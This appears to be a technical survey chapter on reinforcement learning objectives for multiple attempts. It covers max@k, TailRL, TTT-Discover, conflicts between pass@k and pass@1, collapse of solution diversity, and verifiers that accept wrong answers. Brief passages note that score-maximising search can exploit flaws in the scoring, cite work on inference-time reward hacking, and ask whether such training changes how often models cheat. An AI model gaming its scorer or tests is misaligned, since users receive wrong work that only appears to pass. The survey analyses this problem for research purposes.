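When scores are graded, an attempt can give up some average quality for a better chance of an exceptional result, such as a much faster program, a much tighter numerical bound or a much smaller prediction error. This differs from a single pass/fail prompt, where, as explained earlier, taking more risk is not a separate strategy from raising the chance of passing.

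*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) treats a graded score as a large set of pass marks. Let p(τ) be the chance that one attempt scores above τ. Training for max@k, the expected highest of k scores, multiplies the gradient of each p(τ) by k(1 − p(τ))^(k − 1), the same weight as in pass@k training, and adds up the results. With a single pass mark, the weight changes only the size of the update, but with many marks the weights also change its direction, towards rare high scores and away from common moderate ones.

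### Aiming close to the edge

Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a policy that produces a single number, x, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training can change only the mean. The reward is x² if x is between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. A program that runs faster the more memory it uses, but crashes if it exceeds a limit, would pose a similar problem.

The best mean for one attempt is about 0.86, which leaves some margin for error. For eight attempts, it is about 0.97:

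| Mean of x | Attempts that score zero | Average reward | Expected best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 8% | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 0.97 | 38% | 0.51 | 0.94 |

With a single attempt, overshooting loses the whole reward. In a set of eight with a mean of 0.97, about three attempts overshoot, but the chance that all eight do is about 0.05%, and one of the others usually lands just below 1. The spread is the same in both rows, so the extra risk comes entirely from the difference in their means.

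### Sharing out the reward

To estimate max@k from n attempts, Walder and Karkhanis sort the scores from lowest to highest and give the i-th score a weight of C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k). This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts in which that score is the highest. For four programs that score 50, 60, 70 and 90, the weights are:

| Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
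| 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Estimated max@k | 67.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

Training uses the leave-one-out baseline described earlier, so each attempt's reward is k/n times the average amount by which it beats the best of the others in a set of k. With k = 2, the four programs get rewards of 0, 1.7, 5 and 15.

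None of these rewards is negative, so training raises the probability of mediocre programs as well as the best one. These effects cancel out on average but add noise. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, remove this noise with a method called MaxPO. Each attempt's reward is the average best score of the sets that include it minus the average best score of the sets that leave it out. On the same scale as before, the four programs now get −5, −5, −1.7 and 11.7. The rewards always add up to zero, and here only the best program gets a positive one.

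When Takashiro and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, MaxPO reduced an estimate of the gradient's variance by 77.4% compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method. It also raised pass@256 on mathematics problems by 2.4% for that model and by 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Those problems were scored pass/fail, so the experiments don't show how much MaxPO helps a language model with graded scores.

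### An objective between the average and the maximum

In January 2026, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, introduced a method called TTT-Discover for finding record-breaking solutions to scientific and engineering problems. It trains a model on just one problem, the one the user wants to solve, and returns the best solution from the whole run. Instead of choosing a value of k, it maximises

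log E[exp(βR)]

where R is an attempt's reward, E is the average over the policy's attempts, and β is a positive number. Dividing the result by β puts it on the same scale as the scores. If the four programs above are equally likely outcomes, the objective has these values:

| β | Objective divided by β | Share of the weight on the program that scores 90 |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 67.5 (the average) | 25% |
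| 0.01 | 68.6 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 73.2 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 78.0 | 83% |
| 1 | 88.6 | almost 100% |
| very large | 90 (the maximum) | 100% |

The last column shows how strongly each attempt influences the update. An attempt's weight is proportional to exp(βR), so a higher β concentrates the training on the best attempts.

For normally distributed scores, the objective divided by β equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance. For the programming styles described earlier, this gives 70 + 12.5β for the safe style and 60 + 112.5β for the risky one, so the risky style has the higher value when β is above 0.1.

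A fixed β works poorly because the gaps between scores change during training. Early on, a few lucky attempts may score far above the rest, and a high β would let them dominate the update. Later, improvements become small. If four programs scored 89.5, 89.6, 89.7 and 89.9, a β of 0.05 would give the best one 25.3% of the weight, barely more than an equal share of 25%, and the model would learn almost nothing from its success.

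TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of attempts. It raises β until the weights differ from equal weights by a fixed amount of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. That amount is ln 2, the divergence when half the attempts share the weight equally and the other half get none. For scores of 50, 60, 70 and 90, this gives a β of about 0.09, and the best program gets 79% of the weight. For the closely spaced scores, β rises to about 9, which produces exactly the same set of weights.

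### Building on earlier solutions

A model that starts from scratch each time can make only limited progress in one attempt. TTT-Discover keeps an archive of up to about 1,000 earlier solutions and asks the model to improve on one of them, so its attempts are not independent.

TTT-Discover chooses which solutions to build on by adapting a formula from the game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero values a move by the average result of the simulated games that follow it, but TTT-Discover values an earlier solution by the best result that any attempt has reached directly from it. If one solution has led to nine failures and a record, and another to ten modest improvements, the one that led to the record ranks higher. The formula adds a bonus for solutions that the model has rarely built on, and each training step avoids using a solution together with its ancestors or descendants, so that the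 search doesn't narrow to a single line of solutions.

### Results on single problems

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. Each run had 50 training steps and cost about $500. Each step used 512 attempts, 64 from each of eight starting points. For comparison, they also made the same total number of attempts, 25,600, with the model before this training and kept the best.

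| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
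| AtCoder contest on computational geometry (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from gene measurements in blood cells (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first three rows list numerical bounds in mathematics. TriMul is a calculation used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and programmers had competed to make it run as fast as possible.

TTT-Discover beat the best of 25,600 attempts on every problem in the table, and most of its results were records at the time. The exception is the second inequality, for which Google's AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.9610. In another programming competition, TTT-Discover did no better than the best human entry. Sampling alone sometimes did surprisingly well too, and on Erdős's problem the best of 25,600 attempts also beat AlphaEvolve's previous record of 0.380924.

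This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the objective, since TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions. The researchers separated the two on the TriMul task, using their own timing equipment:

| Training objective | Starting point | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β fixed at 2 | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
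| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

Reuse made the largest difference. Training barely helped without it, whatever the objective. When reuse was included, training for the average reward cut the best time by only 4%, while the exponential objective with an adaptive β cut it by 42%. Adapting β also mattered, because the version with a fixed β didn't beat the best human program. This is strong evidence for the objective, but only on this one task, and the researchers say more tuning could have improved the weaker versions.

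### When the search narrows too soon

The exponential objective rewards high scores but doesn't reward trying different approaches. Once one approach gives the best scores, training makes it more likely, and the model may stop trying others that would eventually have done better.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) observed this in much smaller runs, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 attempts per step. They sorted the correct solutions into families of algorithms. By the fifth round of training with TTT-Discover, the variety of families had fallen to 0.65 bits, equivalent to using about 1.6 families equally often. Their own method trains five versions of the model side by side and gives a bonus to attempts on which the versions disagree. It kept the variety at about 1.42 bits, or 2.7 families, and its best solution was better on three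 of four problems.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a different bonus to the same exponential objective. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change after each token. When the model chooses a token other than its most likely one, the bonus is larger if the network predicts the resulting change badly. The weight on the bonus falls during training.

Averaged over three runs, CURIO did better than TTT-Discover on five of six mathematical problems and matched it on the sixth, at all three model sizes tested. Its largest gain was 18.3%, with a 235-billion-parameter model on a problem about Hadamard matrices, but the gain on that problem was only 3–4% with the two smaller models. For most problems, the researchers chose the bonus strength by testing several values on those same problems, which gives CURIO some advantage.

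It is also unclear whether CURIO finds more ideas. Its programs were more varied, but the measure of variety compares only their length, number of lines and characters. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the underlying solutions differ.

### Raising the chance of every high score

TTT-Discover suits a user with one hard problem. A developer who wants a model whose best attempts score well on many new problems can use Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL), which extends the MaxRL objective described earlier from pass/fail tasks to graded ones.

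If rewards run from 0 to 1, the average reward equals the average of p(τ) over all pass marks. TailRL instead maximises the average of log p(τ), just as MaxRL maximises the log of the success probability. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that TailRL's gradient, like MaxRL's, combines the gradients for every number of attempts, so the developer doesn't have to guess how many attempts users will make.

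In practice, the attempts that exceed each mark share one unit of credit equally. Suppose again that four programs score 50, 60, 70 and 90. All four share the credit for the first 50 points, three share the next 10, two share the 10 after that, and the best program gets all of the last 20. The totals are 12.5, 15.8, 20.8 and 40.8. After the training program subtracts their average, only the best program has a positive reward. If it subtracted the average from the ordinary scores instead, the program that scored 70 would also have a positive reward.

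The clearest test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rewrite slow programs to run faster. An incorrect program scored 0, and a correct one scored its speed divided by the original's, so copying the original scored 1. At the start, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. Under two standard methods that train for the average reward, the model learned to copy the original. More than 98% of its attempts were correct, but even the best of 1,024 was no faster than the original. With TailRL, more of its attempts were incorrect, but the best of 1,024 was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

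The TailRL model also had a much higher average reward, 2.92 compared with just under 1, even though average reward is what the standard methods are designed to maximize. Training with the standard methods converged on copying before the model had produced enough fast programs to learn from. Part of TailRL's benefit therefore came from better exploration during training rather than from trading away average reward.

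On another task, the model had to draw a box around an object in a photograph. Training with TailRL matched training for max@k on the best of 1,024 attempts, and the average attempt was much more accurate, probably because TailRL, like MaxRL, keeps giving weight to successes that are already common.

### Whether the average still matters

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that the average quality of the attempts doesn't matter in a discovery problem, because the user keeps one solution and has no further use for the model. The model can fail nearly every time as long as it succeeds once. This argument is reasonable for a numerical bound that anyone can check. Mathematicians can use the new bound for Erdős's problem without knowing how many bad constructions came before it.

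The argument doesn't apply if a developer keeps the TailRL-trained model to use on new tasks, because some users will make only one attempt. In the program-rewriting test, those users would get an incorrect program more often than with a model that copies its input, although they would also get faster programs.

Discarding the model also discards whatever it has learned about how to search. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessTTT*, point out that the lessons in one model's parameters are hard to transfer to a stronger model. They leave the problem-solving model unchanged and train a second model to write its instructions, tools and search procedure, together called a harness. The training reward favours the harnesses that lead to the best solutions. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat the best reported system on nine of fourteen problems when given harnesses developed with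 a 27-billion-parameter model. People can also read and edit a harness, which they can't easily do with a model's parameters.

The solution itself may have to work in new conditions. TTT-Discover's noise-removal program did well on two sets of cells that played no part in its training, but Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed it, warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight. (A search for the highest score can also exploit flaws in the scoring.)

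Finally, the average matters more when attempts are expensive. TTT-Discover's attempts cost about two cents each, so a user can afford thousands of failures. If each attempt needed a $100 laboratory test, the same search would cost more than $2.5 million. A user who could afford only a few attempts would need a larger share of them to be good. The best aim in the one-dimensional example moves away from the edge when k is small for the same reason.

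Long training may not help on a small budget either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested training on individual programming tasks with 320 attempts instead of 25,600. One or two training steps worked best, and further steps made the results worse because the model concentrated too heavily on a few solutions. But those experiments trained for the average reward with ordinary GRPO, so it is unclear whether results would have kept improving with the exponential objective.

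## What training for several attempts does to one attempt

Training a model for pass@8 can make it worse at single attempts, as happened when researchers trained Llama 3.1 on competitive programming problems. This matters because many users make only one attempt, and others have no reliable way to choose among several.

On any one prompt, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a positive weight, so a small step that raises pass@1 also raises pass@k, and vice versa. It isn't obvious, then, how the two objectives can conflict on a collection of prompts.

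### How prompts interfere with one another

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* explains how pass@k training can lower average pass@1. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps with one prompt can hurt performance on another. Pass@k training gives most of its weight to hard prompts, and average pass@1 can fall if the changes that help with those prompts hurt performance on easy ones.

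The crash with two possible causes is the extreme case. Because the error reports are identical, any increase in the probability of repair B lowers the probability of repair A by the same amount. When the model makes repair A 90% of the time, the average pass@1 gradient has a net pull of 0.2 towards repair A and the average pass@2 gradient has a net pull of 0.6 towards repair B, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

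In general, two prompts interfere negatively when the inner product of their gradients (the sum of the products of their matching components) is negative. A small step along one prompt's gradient then raises that prompt's objective and lowers the other's. If the inner product is positive, the step raises both.

Let a be the inner product of one prompt's gradient with the average pass@1 gradient, and let w be the prompt's pass@k weight. A prompt with a negative a is one where improvement tends to lower pass@1 overall. Then

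inner product of the average pass@k and pass@1 gradients = average of (w × a)

The plain average of a is never negative, because it equals the squared length of the pass@1 gradient. The weighted average can be negative if a is negative for the prompts with large weights. In the crash example, if the gradient of the probability of repair A has length 1, a is 0.2 for crashes from cause A and −0.2 for crashes from cause B. The weighted average for k = 2 is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1.8 × 0.2 = −0.12.

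The same quantity equals the average weight times the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, plus the covariance of w and a. A conflict therefore requires a to be lower for hard prompts than for easy ones, by enough that the negative covariance outweighs the first term. If no two prompts interfere negatively, there is no conflict for any k.

Raising k shifts more of the weight to hard prompts, so a conflict becomes more likely when those are the prompts that interfere. The paper proves that if every strongly interfering prompt is harder than all the others, the gradients must conflict once k is large enough. It also notes that real prompts may not separate so cleanly by difficulty.

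Prompts that are merely similar can also interfere. In another of the paper's examples, two prompts look nearly the same to a very simple model but have opposite answers. The model solves the first 86% of the time and the second 10%. For k = 10, the second prompt has a weight of 3.9 and the first less than a millionth. One large training step raises pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. Because these two prompts differ slightly, a model that learned to tell them apart could solve both, but no amount of training would make that possible for the identical crash reports.

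### How much single attempts lose

The researchers then trained a real model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, for pass@8. They repeated the training five times, each on 2,000 randomly chosen problems, and tested it on 500 other problems with 32 attempts at each. The last column shows the cosine of the angle between the two average gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

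| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07 | 83.80 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.79 | 84.48 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.19 | 85.01 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.46 | 85.03 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.67 | 85.45 | −0.25 |

Compared with the model's own starting point, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40. The gradients were almost perpendicular at the start and in conflict by step 125, which fits the explanation. Comparing the model with a copy trained for pass@1 on the same problems would show more clearly how much of the fall is due to the objective. The researchers point out that the condition describes one moment in training, so pass@1 might stop falling or recover later.

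They also looked for interference in two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They kept only problems that the models almost always or almost never solved, which makes a conflict easier to find. Improving performance on the hard problems tended to lower average pass@1, and the pass@k weights were enough to make the overall inner product negative.

Walder and Karkhanis did compare models trained for different values of k. These are the percentages of held-out problems solved:

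| Model and task | pass@1 after training for k = 1 | pass@1 after training for k = 8 | pass@16 after training for k = 1 | pass@16 after training for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B), mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

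Training for k = 8 lowered pass@1 by between 1.6 and 3.8 points and raised pass@16 by between 5 and 11 points. A small increase in k can cause most of the drop in pass@1. For Llama 3.1 on programming, training for k = 2 already lowered pass@1 by 2.5 points.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how people use the model. Suppose some users of the Llama programming model request one attempt and the rest request sixteen, with tests that always identify a correct program. Training for k = 8 then raises the overall success rate if fewer than about 63% of users request only one attempt.

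On the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@1 from 2.0% to 26.7% for Gemma 2 and from 3.3% to 29.7% for Llama 3.1. The models could solve very few of these puzzles at first, so there was little existing success to lose, and training for pass@1 stalled before it produced many successes to reinforce.

All of these experiments tested models on mathematics, programming or puzzles, so they don't show whether pass@k training changes how often a model cheats, refuses a harmful request or admits that it doesn't know something. Interference could affect those behaviours too, because they depend on the same parameters, so developers should test for it.

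### Training for many attempts first and one attempt later

A simple way to reduce the loss in pass@1 is to lower k during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. It matched the pass@1 of a model trained with k = 1 throughout, and had a higher pass@k for every larger k they tested. The idea is that the model first learns to solve more problems occasionally, then learns to solve them reliably.

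Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the same order of training on three models. Two are Qwen2.5 models, which they trained on logic and number puzzles. The third is a ByteDance model that answers questions about pictures. The table shows pass@1 as a percentage:

| Model | Before training | pass@1 training | pass@k training | pass@k, then pass@1 |
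|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.7 | 12.9 | 17.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 10.9 | 45.2 | 44.5 | 46.8 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small | 62.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 | 64.4 |

Training in two stages gave all three models their best pass@1 and pass@k. Chen and colleagues conclude that pass@k training does not harm pass@1. That is a little too strong, because the 32B model and the ByteDance model each scored 0.7 points lower on pass@1 after pass@k training than after pass@1 training. The second stage more than made up the difference.

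Part of the 7B model's large gain came from cryptography puzzles, on which it scored 1.2% after pass@1 training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both stages. The 32B model reached 95.8% on the same puzzles with pass@1 training alone, which may be why it gained so little from the extra stage. Pass@k training seems to help most when a model can use a skill but does so too rarely for pass@1 training to reinforce it.

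The 7B model also did better on tasks outside its training. On KORBench, a collection of reasoning problems with unfamiliar rules, its pass@1 was 47.7% after pass@k training and 37.7% after pass@1 training.

Chen and colleagues' method may have reduced the harm to easy prompts. It rescales the rewards much as GRPO does, so their pass@8 training makes its largest total adjustments on prompts the model solves about a quarter of the time, rather than on those it almost never solves.

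MaxRL avoids a separate second stage, because it never gives a prompt less weight than pass@1 training would. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, the Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL matched or beat those trained with GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k.

Training for several attempts can take longer to improve results on one attempt. In one experiment, researchers trained a 360-million-parameter model on a fixed set of school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook it only after about 30, but kept improving until the end of training.

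None of these methods can remove the conflict in the crash example. Maximum likelihood training would have the model make repair A 60% of the time, which gives a pass@1 of 0.52 instead of 0.60. Switching to k = 1 at the end would restore the 0.60, but the model would then make repair A every time, and extra attempts would add nothing. A better training method can therefore avoid losses only on prompts that the model can tell apart.

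*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* suggests more direct remedies, such as capping the weights on hard prompts or blocking updates that would lower pass@1. The researchers have not yet tested them on language models.

### The case against pass@k as an objective

Yu (2025) argues in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* that developers should use pass@k to measure models, not to train them. In this view, a high pass@k results from good exploration but cannot produce it.

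For a single prompt, the pass@k and pass@1 gradients lie along the same line. When gradients are averaged over prompts, the pass@k gradient usually points in a different direction because the weights differ from prompt to prompt. The measured cosine of −0.25 shows that the change can be large. Part of Yu's argument is that the pass@k gradient offers nothing new because it is "strictly collinear" with the pass@1 gradient, but Yu wrongly extends this from one prompt to the average.

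Yu also points out that training for pass@k doesn't help on a prompt where every sampled attempt fails. Training for pass@1 has the same limit. The two objectives differ on prompts that the model rarely solves. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, and pass@8 training gives the prompt about 7.5 times the weight that pass@1 training does. The ARC-AGI-1 results suggest that this extra weight can be valuable.

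The objection is stronger for prompts that the model already solves about half the time. Pass@8 training gives these prompts almost no weight, so the model would still fail about half the time for a user who gets one attempt. This is a better argument for lowering k later in training, or for using MaxRL, than for avoiding pass@k altogether.

Yu's last argument is about a prompt with two kinds of correct solution, one common and one very rare. If the rare one has a probability of 0.1%, eight attempts have less than a 1% chance of including it. Training reinforces the common one, and as its probability approaches 1, pass@k and pass@1 become almost equal. Pass@k doesn't prevent this, because a second way to solve a prompt adds nothing to the score. Yu therefore recommends methods that reward exploration directly.

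### What training for one attempt does to a set

Ordinary training for pass@1 can do the opposite, improving single attempts but making large sets of attempts worse. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 30%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

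Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a long debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which reported this pattern in many models. They tested models before and after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

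With enough attempts, a model may guess the right number without reasoning correctly. To check whether the original models had done this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The researchers also found the same crossover in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by luck.

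When its temperature was raised until its outputs were as random as the original model's, the trained model did slightly better but did not close the gap. Training had therefore reduced more than the randomness of its word choice.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, but did not teach them new kinds of reasoning. Later results show that the narrowing can be avoided. MaxRL usually raised pass@k above the original model's even for large k, and training for pass@8 let models solve many more ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The choice of objective therefore seems to explain at least part of the 2025 finding.

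### Solving more problems in fewer ways

A model can solve more problems while using fewer ways to solve each one. Pass@k can't detect this, so *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark with five kinds of task that all have several correct solutions. In one, the model has to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. A program identifies which solution the model has found. The main measure of diversity is the chance that two correct attempts at the same problem give different solutions.

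After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's solutions were less diverse in 14 of 15 comparisons. The comparisons covered three training methods, including MaxRL, so although MaxRL solves more problems, it doesn't necessarily preserve different solutions. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, one of the three methods, that number fell to as few as 22.

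The strongest models also repeat themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-colouring problems, and all 1,024 were correct, but it found only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues didn't have earlier versions of this model to compare, so they couldn't tell which part of its training caused the repetition.

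Producing the same solution on every attempt does no harm if any correct solution will do. It matters if a user rejects the first solution for a reason that the verifier doesn't check, such as the program being hard to maintain, because seven more copies of the same program would not help.

The cause is a feedback loop. Suppose a model finds one correct solution in 30% of attempts and another in 20%. Both earn the same reward, but training reinforces the first more often because it appears more often, which widens the gap. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simple model with several equally good actions, standard reinforcement learning eventually settles on one of them. A penalty for moving away from the original policy prevents this, but the good actions then keep their original proportions, so training can't make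 the policy more varied than it was at the start.

Reinforcement learning may not be where most of the variety disappears. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured it after each stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers have published every stage. The first stage teaches the model to imitate example answers. The second teaches it to prefer the better answer in each of many pairs, and the third is reinforcement learning. The figures show the change in variety, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the original model's variety:

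| Model | Imitation | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think model lost most of its variety by imitating just two other models. Turning off its reasoning did not bring the variety back.

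These results are hard to compare directly with ModeBench because Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the meaning of the final answers varied, including wrong answers, while ModeBench counts different correct solutions. Some of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 was harmless because the models were making fewer kinds of mistake. When the researchers looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

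### Keeping the variety

When Dang and colleagues trained small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, pass@1 kept rising but pass@k soon began to fall. They recovered some of the lost pass@k, with little extra computation, by averaging the parameters of the final model with those of a version saved early in training. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the final model and a higher pass@k than the early one. Raising the temperature could not improve both pass@1 and pass@k, because it made the attempts more varied but less accurate. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data.

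To stop a model from forgetting solutions during reinforcement learning, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each different correct solution it finds. The model is regularly retrained on these examples with equal weight, so it practises rare solutions as much as common ones. With a 500-million-parameter model, adding this method to MaxRL raised pass@8 by 90% compared with the GRPO variant and almost doubled the effective number of solutions. The method improved both accuracy and diversity at all three model sizes tested.

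This training can only preserve solutions that the model has already found, and it needs a program that can tell one solution from another. Nobody has such a program for many tasks, such as writing an essay or designing a large piece of software. A simpler option for a user who can't retrain the model is to combine attempts from different models, which tend to settle on different solutions. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that attempts from two models together covered more solutions than attempts from either one alone.

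## When the verifier makes mistakes

The attempt with the highest score isn't always the best one. A program can pass every test and still contain a bug that no test covers. More attempts raise the chance of getting a good result, but also of getting a bad one that the verifier scores too highly.

### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and a user keeps the first program that passes. If the success probability p is 0.1, an attempt is correct and accepted with probability 0.1, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The program the user keeps is therefore correct with probability 0.1/0.145, or 69%. If p is 0.01, that probability falls to 17%.

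This percentage is the verifier's *precision* on the prompt, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that the user ends up with a correct program:

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts a single attempt. As n grows, the formula approaches the precision and stops there. For p = 0.01:

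| Attempts | At least one is correct | User gets a correct program | User gets a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 8 | 8% | 7% | 32% |
| 64 | 47% | 16% | 82% |
| 512 | 99% | 17% | 83% |

With 512 attempts, the set almost certainly contains a correct program, but the user will probably get a wrong one.

A wrong attempt that the verifier accepts is a false positive. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof has no such ceiling. If it sometimes rejects correct proofs, the user only needs more attempts. But rejecting correct attempts lowers the ceiling if the verifier also accepts some wrong ones. If the test suite rejected half of the correct programs, its precision at p = 0.1 would fall from 69% to 53%.

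### What happened with real tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) to challenge the hope that a weak model with enough attempts could match a strong one. If a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, the weak model won't match the strong one however many attempts it makes.

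They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

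Across a set of tasks, precision also falls as attempts continue. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy HumanEval tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones. They also estimated that 58% of the tasks are easy and that the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. At these rates, an accepted program is wrong 16% of the time if it came from the first attempt, 42% if from the second, and 58% if from the third. The model usually solves easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones.

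If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free. In the experiments, when a wrong program cost four times as much as a correct one was worth, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models tested. (If the cost is high enough, it is best not to use the model's answer at all.)

Iyengar repeated the comparison in 2026 with a different measure, the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the tests. On HumanEval, this share rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong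 programs pass. Programs that pass are then correct 97% of the time for the strong model and 88% for the weak one. A developer who changes models should therefore measure the verifier's errors again.

### The winner's curse

Suppose the verifier gives each attempt a score equal to its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest-scoring of 16 attempts scores, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.5 points. Since quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, on average only half of this lead, 1.25 points, comes from quality, and the rest comes from error. With a perfect verifier, the selected attempt's quality would average 1.77 points above the mean.

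Economists call this the *winner's curse*. When bidders at an auction each estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder tends to overestimate it and pay too much. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that best-of-n has the same problem. Selection can still help despite the curse. In this example, the chosen attempt's quality keeps rising with n, but by only half as much as its score.

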